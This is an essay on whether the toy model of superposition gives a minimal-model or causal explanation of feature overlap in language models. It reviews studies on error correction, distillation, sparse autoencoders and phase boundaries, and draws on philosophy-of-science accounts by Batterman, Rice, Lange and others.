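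The principled ways to test a connection are to compare it with the one an uncompressed network would have, or to delete it and see whether the loss rises. With 10 million features in each layer, there would be 100 trillion connections to test. A weight matrix between two layers of width 4,096 contains only about 17 million numbers, so the network cannot set most of these connections independently. Olah, Turner and Conerly asked readers to treat their results like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting. Their note supports the limited conclusion that the toy model reproduces some of the clutter in a real model's weights but makes it unrealistically easy to recognise.

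### Many layers instead of one

Any interference that gets past the toy model's ReLU becomes part of the output. In a language model, later layers could clean up interference from earlier ones. In theories of computation in superposition, this error correction is necessary because small errors would otherwise accumulate from layer to layer.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, looked for error correction by disturbing the activations of language models. They reasoned that a network that corrects errors should respond more to a disturbance along one feature than to an equally strong one spread over many. They described the response by a power p, where a value of 2 means the spread makes no difference. If p is 4, a disturbance along a single feature has about three times the effect of one divided equally among 100 features.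 They found p above 2 for three kinds of direction that plausibly correspond to features, including those found by sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split activations into features. For random directions and principal components, p was close to 2.

This evidence is indirect, since other nonlinear behaviour might also give p above 2. They checked the method on a toy model of error correction with known features, where p was above 2 for the true directions and fell towards 2 as they rotated away from those directions. The weekday results are also consistent with error correction. Gupta and colleagues found that the contrast between the flat regions around each day and the steep regions between days grew as the disturbance passed through later layers, as if the network were pulling activations back towards the nearest day.

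Error correction would make interference less harmful than in the toy model, so a narrower network could store every feature. But the correction itself takes up neurons, and these experiments don't measure the net effect on the critical width.

A deep network also has to hold features until a later step uses them. In Sharma and colleagues (2026), which Shi and colleagues review, small recurrent networks had to reproduce their inputs after a delay. A two-dimensional state held five features with no delay, three after one step, two after two steps and one after three or more. Language models can access earlier words through attention, so these numbers don't carry over directly. But the results do show that the number of features a network of a given width can hold depends on when it has to use them.

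### A loss floor in narrow models

Sarkar and Deka's *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) is the most direct attempt to find the toy model's phases in a language model. Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate the predictions of a larger "teacher". A student below a certain size stops improving at some loss, however long it is trained. Sarkar and Deka argue that such a student is too narrow to store all of the teacher's features, so it keeps the most important ones and loses the rest.

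Their teacher was Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers and a width of 1,024. They trained sparse autoencoders on three of its layers to count its features. In layer 12 they found 28,665 features, about 218 of them active at a time. Their formula for the width needed to fit all of these features comes from compressed sensing, but it is algebraically the same as Guo and colleagues' expression Ē log(n/Ē) with a prefactor of 1. It gives 218 × log(28,665/218) ≈ 1,065 for layer 12, and 1,147 and 1,186 for the other two layers.

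They then trained five students with the teacher's depth and different widths. The loss measures how far a student's predictions are from the teacher's and is zero if they agree exactly.

| Student width | Features that should be lost | Loss per token |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 25,219 | 1.320 |
| 256 | 21,773 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 14,881 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 7,989 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 1,097 | 0.586 |

The loss falls with width as Sarkar and Deka's theory predicts, but almost any theory would predict that. Their distinctive prediction is a change in behaviour at the critical width of 1,065, which the experiment could not show because every student was narrower than that. A smooth power law without a threshold, 11.6/m^0.47 + 0.13, fits the five losses slightly better (R² = 0.998) than their theory does (R² = 0.993), although it has one more adjustable constant.

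The widest student has the same width and depth as the teacher, so a copy of the teacher's weights would bring its loss to zero, yet its loss was 0.586. Sarkar and Deka attribute this loss to the architecture and add it as a constant to the predicted loss at every width. Incomplete training is a more likely cause. The students trained for 30,000 steps on about 490 million tokens, and when the narrowest one trained for another 10,000 steps, its loss fell by a further 2.8%. Incomplete training may also have raised the other students' losses by different amounts, which would make it uncertain how much of each loss comes from lost features.

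Sarkar and Deka also trained simple classifiers on the students' activations to recognise six properties, such as whether a text is in French or about sports. Even at a width of 128, where 88% of the features should be gone according to the theory, accuracy changed by only 1.3 percentage points on average. They suggest that enough features survive because hundreds of fine-grained ones support each broad property. That is plausible, but the result would be the same if the students had lost no features. They describe a better test, which is to check whether individual features disappear one after another as the width shrinks.

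Some of the reported numbers are inconsistent. The text gives about 7,400 as the number of features active at once in layer 8, but the table of critical widths lists 235. With 7,400, the formula would give a critical width of about 10,600, ten times the teacher's width. For the tests on small toy models, the abstract reports a median accuracy above 93%, but the text gives 93.9% as the mean percentage *error*. The correlation between predicted and measured losses in those tests was 0.93, so the formula at least ranked the losses well.

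Guo and colleagues reasonably cite this study as consistent with their theory, but the study does not locate a transition. The other evidence of a phase is Liu and colleagues' finding that the output layer represents every token. That finding does not show whether the earlier layers represent everything a model might store.

### What sparse autoencoders can count

Sparse autoencoders alone cannot measure the large toy model's order parameter, the fraction of features represented, in a language model. They have extracted millions of directions from language models, many of which people can interpret, and the disturbance experiments suggest that the models treat these directions differently from random ones. But an autoencoder can find only features that the model represents, and the fraction's denominator also includes the features that the model dropped. Someone would have to get that total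 from the text, without relying on the model's activations.

The numerator is uncertain too, because it depends on the autoencoder's settings. Sarkar and Deka gave theirs 32,768 slots, and 28,665 of them were in use in layer 12, so the count could not have been much higher. The number of active features depends on the strength of the penalty that keeps it small. These choices matter because with 207 active features instead of 218, the predicted width would have been just below 1,024. The features' importance also dropped sharply after about the 3,000th. Counting only those 3,000 would lower the predicted width to about 570, which is in the middle of the range they tested, but their results show no sudden change there.

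Autoencoders may also fail to recover the right features. An autoencoder can split one of the network's features into several, which inflates the count. Shi and colleagues report a 2026 result by Korznikov and colleagues that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found directions the model uses.

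### Placing a model on the diagram

We need a language model's width, its number of features (n) and the average number of features active at once (Ē) to tell which phase it is in. The width is known for models with published weights (4,096 dimensions for Llama-3.1-8B, for example). The other two numbers are guesses, and plausible guesses put the model on either side of the phase boundary. The table gives the critical width calculated from Ē log(n/Ē).

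| Total number of features | 300 active at once | 600 active at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2,400 | 4,500 |
| 10 million | 3,100 | 5,800 |
| 1 billion | 4,500 | 8,600 |

With 10 million features, a model of width 4,096 would store all of them if 300 were active at once, but not if 600 were. Activation density matters most, as in the large toy model, and it is also the quantity an autoencoder's sparsity penalty affects most directly.

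The formula also gives the critical width only up to a factor of order one, and a factor of 1.5 either way could move four of the six entries in the table across 4,096. The boundary may be blurred in language models too, because unequal feature frequencies shift the transition and, if unequal enough, remove it. Different layers hold different features, so one model could be on different sides of the boundary at different layers.

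Closed models are even harder to place. In their 2025 note, Olah and colleagues wrote that Anthropic was training tools that extract tens of millions of features, and worried that it would ultimately need billions. The note gives neither the width of the models nor the number of features active at once. Even if both were public, the critical width would still depend on the total number of features. With 300 active at once, it would rise from about 3,100 for 10 million features to 4,500 for a billion.

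## Batterman and Rice's three questions put to superposition

Nobody can yet place a language model on the toy model's phase diagram, but the toy model might still explain something about language models that doesn't depend on their position there. Researchers have used it to account for four different things:

- that features overlap at all
- where the boundary between two phases lies
- the regular shapes that features form
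- the fall of the loss as 1/width

The toy model and language models most plausibly share the three "generic ingredients" that Guo and colleagues name: sparse features, a limited width and a nonlinearity. Batterman and Rice's three questions are then why these ingredients are necessary for superposition, why the rest of a language model is irrelevant to it, and why language models have these ingredients.

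### Why features overlap

Superposition requires limited width. A network with as many dimensions as features can give each feature its own dimension and reproduce it perfectly, so it would gain nothing from overlap.

A nonlinearity is necessary only if the features are independent. Principal component analysis is purely linear, but it typically arranges features with cyclic correlations, like the months, in a circle in three dimensions, so their directions overlap.

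The argument for superposition requires features that don't coincide too often, and sparsity is the usual way to get them. Suppose a network stores feature A in a dimension of its own, as in the two-feature diagram, and B is equally important. Dropping B adds p/3 − p²/4 to the loss, where p is the probability that each feature is active. Storing B opposite A adds q/3, where q is the probability that both are active at once. A hand calculation from these two expressions shows that overlap is better whenever B is active in less than a fraction 1 − 0.75p of the inputs that contain A. If each feature is active 10% of the time, this limit is 92.5%. If the two features never occur together, overlap adds no loss even when each is active half the time. In the general version that Guo and colleagues derived, the loss from overlap is also proportional to the probability that both features are active.

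The three ingredients are not sufficient, however. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a network with all three to compute functions of its inputs, but under squared error it ignored half of the inputs.

The same comparison of losses shows that many other details are irrelevant to storage. The distribution of feature strengths changes the size of both errors, but for any width and any importance, dropping a feature still adds more loss than overlapping it once p is small enough. The argument doesn't cover attention, depth or next-token prediction. For those we have only the observation that several language models give every token a direction in the output layer, even though that layer has far fewer dimensions than there are tokens.

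It is easier to see why language models have the three ingredients. Engineers limit the width because every extra dimension requires more computation, and they include nonlinear functions because a stack of linear layers can do no more than a single one. Most features are rare because most subjects don't come up in most texts. For tokens, the rarity follows from there being exactly one next token, so in a vocabulary of 50,000 the average token is the right one once in 50,000 times, and no two are ever right together. These are separate facts about engineering and text, and the comparison of losses explains none of them, just as the arithmetic of averaging did not explain why coin tosses have a finite variance.

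### Where the boundary lies

The position of the boundary is the least promising candidate for a shared behaviour, because it depends on how strong the features are when active. Because the statistics of the data determine the critical width and the loss, Guo and colleagues suggest that researchers might use both to estimate the number of features in natural language indirectly. This could work only because these quantities are not universal, just as a chemist can identify a liquid by its boiling point only because boiling points differ between liquids.

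The form of the large toy model's boundary, Ē log(n/Ē), looks more robust, since the threshold in compressed sensing has the same form. Guo and colleagues connect the two by pointing out that when the width is too small for a single threshold to decode a fixed set of directions, a trained network also doesn't benefit from storing everything.

A counting argument suggests why this expression keeps recurring. Specifying which 50 of 10,000 features are active takes about 450 bits, and the natural logarithm of the number of possible choices is roughly Ē log(n/Ē) + Ē. If each dimension carries only a few bits about which features are active, any network that has to identify them needs a width of this order. The count doesn't depend on the weights or the training, which is a reason to think that they don't affect the form of the boundary. The constant in front does vary between the requirements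 compared earlier, which gave widths from 265 to about 6,700 for the same example.

### Regular shapes

Polygons and other regular arrangements appear when the numbers of active features and dimensions are both small. These shapes disappear in the large-size limit, so the limit doesn't explain them. Whether the directions form a pentagon or two crossed pairs is irrelevant in the physicists' sense, much as the geometry of a magnet's lattice is irrelevant to its critical exponents.

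The analogy with repelling electrons still explains the shapes in a small network, but it is a poor answer to the question about irrelevant details, because making one feature 2.5 times rarer than the others breaks the pentagon.

The circle of weekdays in language models probably has a different origin from the toy model's shapes, so it is weak evidence that those shapes carry over. Seven interchangeable features could form an equally good heptagon in any of 360 orders, so the toy model gives no reason for Tuesday to be next to Monday. The calendar order must come from correlations or meanings that the toy model leaves out.

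### Loss falling as 1/width

The nonlinearity is necessary because a linear network's loss falls too slowly with width. With 10,000 equally important, independent features, its best possible loss is proportional to the number of features minus the width. Doubling the width from 500 to 1,000 lowers the loss by only about 5%, whereas a 1/m law would halve it. Sparsity is also necessary, because with dense features the ReLU cannot separate signal from interference, and the network does little better than a linear one. Finally, the network must store all the features, and they must greatly outnumber the dimensions.

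The case for treating other details as irrelevant is strongest for this behaviour. Cowsik and colleagues replaced the trained weights with hand-built ones and got the same loss, and the geometry of overlaps explains why. Changing the feature frequencies also leaves the exponent near 1, as long as they don't fall off too steeply. But the geometry limits how far this irrelevance extends. In the largest toy models of Liu and colleagues, which had 10,240 features, the number of strongly represented features was much larger than the width m but stayed below about m²/2. For a language model with 4,096 dimensions, m²/2 is 8.4 million. If such a model had tens of millions of features, its exponent could depend on how common the features that weren't strongly represented were.

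Liu and Gore also expect much larger changes to alter only the coefficients, not the exponents, as long as the underlying mechanisms stay the same. Their examples are dividing layers into experts, running the same layers repeatedly in a loop, and using attention to combine the outputs of earlier layers. The condition about mechanisms weakens the prediction, since one could always blame a failure on a changed mechanism. But the experiments would test directly whether such changes are irrelevant, in language models and not only in toy models. Liu and Gore say it is unknown what other universality classes exist and what determines the boundaries between them, so nobody has yet delimited the class in Batterman and Rice's sense.

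We also don't know why language models would store every feature when they are trained with positive weight decay, which makes the toy model drop the rare ones.

### What a renormalization flow would add

The answers so far come from separate arguments based on comparisons of losses, the geometry of overlaps, and experiments with altered networks. A renormalization flow would replace these arguments with one calculation that covers every small change to a network.

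Peraza Coppola and Helias (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, constructed a flow of this kind for weakly nonlinear networks trained on power-law data. The flow describes learning curves, which show how performance changes with the amount of data, and classifies perturbations as relevant or irrelevant. They find a form of universality for large datasets, which they trace to a fixed point resembling a Gaussian process, a model whose outputs jointly follow a bell curve. But they find departures from the usual version in physics, partly because networks lack translation invariance, which a magnet's lattice has because every site has the same surroundings.

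Their flow is not about superposition, and the studies of large toy models by Guo, Cowsik, Liu and their colleagues use other methods. Constructing a flow for the toy model would involve an additional difficulty, because the model's features have no positions and so there are no blocks of neighbours to average over.

Placing two copies of a network side by side doubles the number of features, active features and dimensions, and leaves the loss per feature unchanged. The best network of the doubled size is at least as good as this pair, so doubling never raises the lowest possible loss per feature. Since that loss cannot fall below zero, it approaches a limit with repeated doubling. A large-size limit therefore exists for any distribution of strengths.

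Doubling also affects interference much as repeated averaging affected the coin tosses. For random directions and rare features, a hand calculation puts the fourth cumulant of the interference, divided by the square of its variance, at 5.4/Ē if strengths are spread evenly from zero to some maximum, and at 3/Ē if every active feature has the same strength. With 50 active features, these values are 0.108 and 0.060. After five doublings, they fall to 0.0034 and 0.0019, so both kinds of interference approach the same bell curve.

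But doubling doesn't average the strength of the feature the network is reading out. This strength enters the loss directly at every size, so the boundary still depends on how strengths are distributed.

Doubling also leaves the ratio of the width to the critical width unchanged, because the critical width Ē log(n/Ē) doubles too. In a magnet, the distance from the critical temperature grows with each round of averaging, and the rate of growth determines a critical exponent. Doubling has no growing quantity of this kind, so it yields no exponents for the transition. It also applies only to the interference and the best loss, not to trained weights, and it includes nothing that a language model has and the toy model lacks.

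### The sex ratio as a precedent

The best case for calling the toy model a minimal model starts from Fisher's sex-ratio argument, for which Batterman and Rice did not require a flow. Fisher's argument and the argument for overlapping rare features both rest on comparing payoffs, and both leave out nearly everything about how the animal or the network works. Both also explain their exceptions, since the sex ratio shifts when brothers compete for mates, as Hamilton showed, and a sufficiently wide network gains nothing from overlap.

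Rice's other work supports this comparison. In *Moving Beyond Causes*, he argues that many optimality models are highly idealized equilibrium explanations that don't accurately represent the causes of their targets, and that they can sometimes explain better than causal models for that reason. In *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, he argues that universality can connect a thoroughly distorted model to a real system even if the model misrepresents the factors that make a difference. On this view, the toy model's lack of attention and depth does not disqualify it. The toy model also fits the physicist Nigel Goldenfeld's description, quoted in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, of a minimal model as the one that "most economically caricatures the essential physics".

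The best case against a shared universality class is that the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for Fisher's. A biologist can check Fisher's conditions in a real species, for instance by measuring how much food sons and daughters need. Nobody has a list of a language model's features, so nobody can check how often they coincide. Biologists also found that the sex ratio holds across species with very different mating systems. Researchers have varied the toy model mostly by building other small networks, and one of those variations, from storing features to computing with them, removed the overlap under squared error, so a difference that should be irrelevant within a universality class turned out to matter.

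Optimality also explains less about a trained network than about a population under selection. Selection keeps pushing a population back towards the balanced ratio, but training can stop short of the best arrangement, as it did for Chen, Lau and colleagues, who never saw a pentagon become a hexagon. An argument about the best network therefore explains a trained one only if training comes close to the best.

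I find the case for a minimal model persuasive for one claim, that networks that store many rare features in few dimensions will overlap them.

But Fisher's argument also predicts a number. The corresponding numbers for superposition, such as the critical width, depend on details of the data that nobody has measured in language models.

### Lange's objections and the circularity worry

Lange's asymmetry objection applies here without much change. If a shared class lets the toy model explain a language model, it should also let the language model explain the toy model, but nobody would cite Llama to explain why the toy model arranges five feature vectors in a pentagon. McKenna replied that the explanation concerns a pattern across many systems, so neither system explains the other. On his account, the resemblance between a caricature and real systems prompts scientists to look for an explanation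 of the pattern. Elhage and colleagues instead built the toy model to demonstrate a behaviour they suspected in language models, so the pattern is still partly a conjecture.

The collapse objection is harder to answer for superposition than for magnets. For magnets, Batterman and Rice could reply that the flow explains something that a list of features does not. Without a flow, the toy model and language models share only the three ingredients, and the comparison of losses assumes those ingredients. This is an ordinary common-features explanation, with some evidence about which details don't matter.

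Explaining superposition by membership in a universality class could also become circular. If the class consists of all networks that show superposition, membership cannot explain why they show it. The measuring tools can introduce a less obvious circularity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder is already committed to the theory that features are sparse and correspond to directions. If a researcher trains an autoencoder on a language model, finds that its features are rare, and concludes that the model meets the toy model's conditions, the researcher has assumed part of that conclusion by using the autoencoder.

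As with Fisher's model, the remedy is to define the class by conditions that researchers can check without looking for superposition. They know a model's width and its nonlinear functions from its design. They can count how often words, tokens or human-labelled topics occur in text, and how often two of them occur together, without running the model. These counts cover only features that people can name in advance.

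### The toy model as a causal explanation

On the common-features reading, the toy model explains superposition in language models because the same causes operate in both. Under Woodward's theory of causation, someone could test this by changing one of the causes and seeing whether the overlap between features changes. This is easy in the toy model, where experimenters can widen the network, make features more frequent or remove the ReLU.

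They can also intervene on individual parts. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) tests a method for splitting a network's weights into mechanisms, and uses the toy model because its mechanisms are known. Each column of W should be one mechanism, used only when its feature is active. Deleting the columns for inactive features should barely change the output.

Unlike Batterman and Rice's account, the causal reading requires neither a universality class nor proof that everything else is irrelevant, but it does require evidence that the same change has the same effect in a language model. Liu and colleagues found that overlaps in output layers shrink as width grows, but the models they compared also differ in depth, and some differ in training data. Better evidence would come from training one design at several widths on the same text, or from making a topic rarer in the training data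 and checking whether its direction overlaps more with others.

The two readings support different uses of the toy model. Elhage and colleagues hoped that researchers might push a network out of superposition, but this would work only if interventions had the expected effect in real models. Applying the 1/m law to language models requires showing that the details the toy model omits don't change the exponent, and listing shared causes doesn't establish that.

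### Whether it would count as mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability research that tries to work out how networks compute their outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it by four conditions on its explanations. A minimal-model explanation of why features overlap meets some of them more easily than others:

| Condition | What it requires | Minimal-model explanation of overlap |
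|---|---|---|
| Model-level | It explains the network itself, not the software around it | Met |
| Ontic | It refers to real entities, not merely to helpful idealizations | Debatable |
| Causal-mechanistic | It gives a continuous chain of causes, without gaps | Not met |
| Falsifiable | Evidence could show it to be wrong | Met if it predicts something measurable, such as an exponent |

It is debatable whether the toy model's explanation meets the ontic condition. The toy model is an idealization, but sparse features and limited width may be real properties of a language model. As an example of a non-ontic explanation, Ayonrinde and Jaburi give Varma and colleagues' (2023) appeal to the hypothesised efficiency of a network's circuits. Explaining superposition by the benefits and drawbacks of storing a feature is similar, although one can calculate these exactly in the toy model.

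The causal-mechanistic condition excludes explanations that appeal to general laws or to purposes. An explanation by universality class resembles an appeal to general laws. "Features overlap because this lowers the loss" sounds like an appeal to purpose, though training provides a causal process behind it, as selection does for Fisher. Sullivan defends causal explanation by arguing that a simplified description can keep causal information. That would not be enough to meet the condition, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi require every step of the process.

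They also want an explanation to be faithful to a particular model, meaning that its intermediate steps match the model's activations layer by layer. The toy model has one hidden layer and a language model has dozens, so their layers can't be matched this way. But this standard is for explaining how one network generalizes from its training data. Asking why many kinds of networks overlap their features is more like asking why struts in general buckle.

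Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on its purpose and how much precision that requires, so they don't claim that other kinds of interpretability are useless. They also acknowledge that low-level explanations may be hard to turn into higher-level ones, which they compare to the open question of whether the laws of thermodynamics can be derived from particle physics. For magnets and fluids, the renormalization group connects a lower level to a higher one. The toy model has made such a connection only for its own loss, where the individual weights drop out and a few statistics of the features remain.
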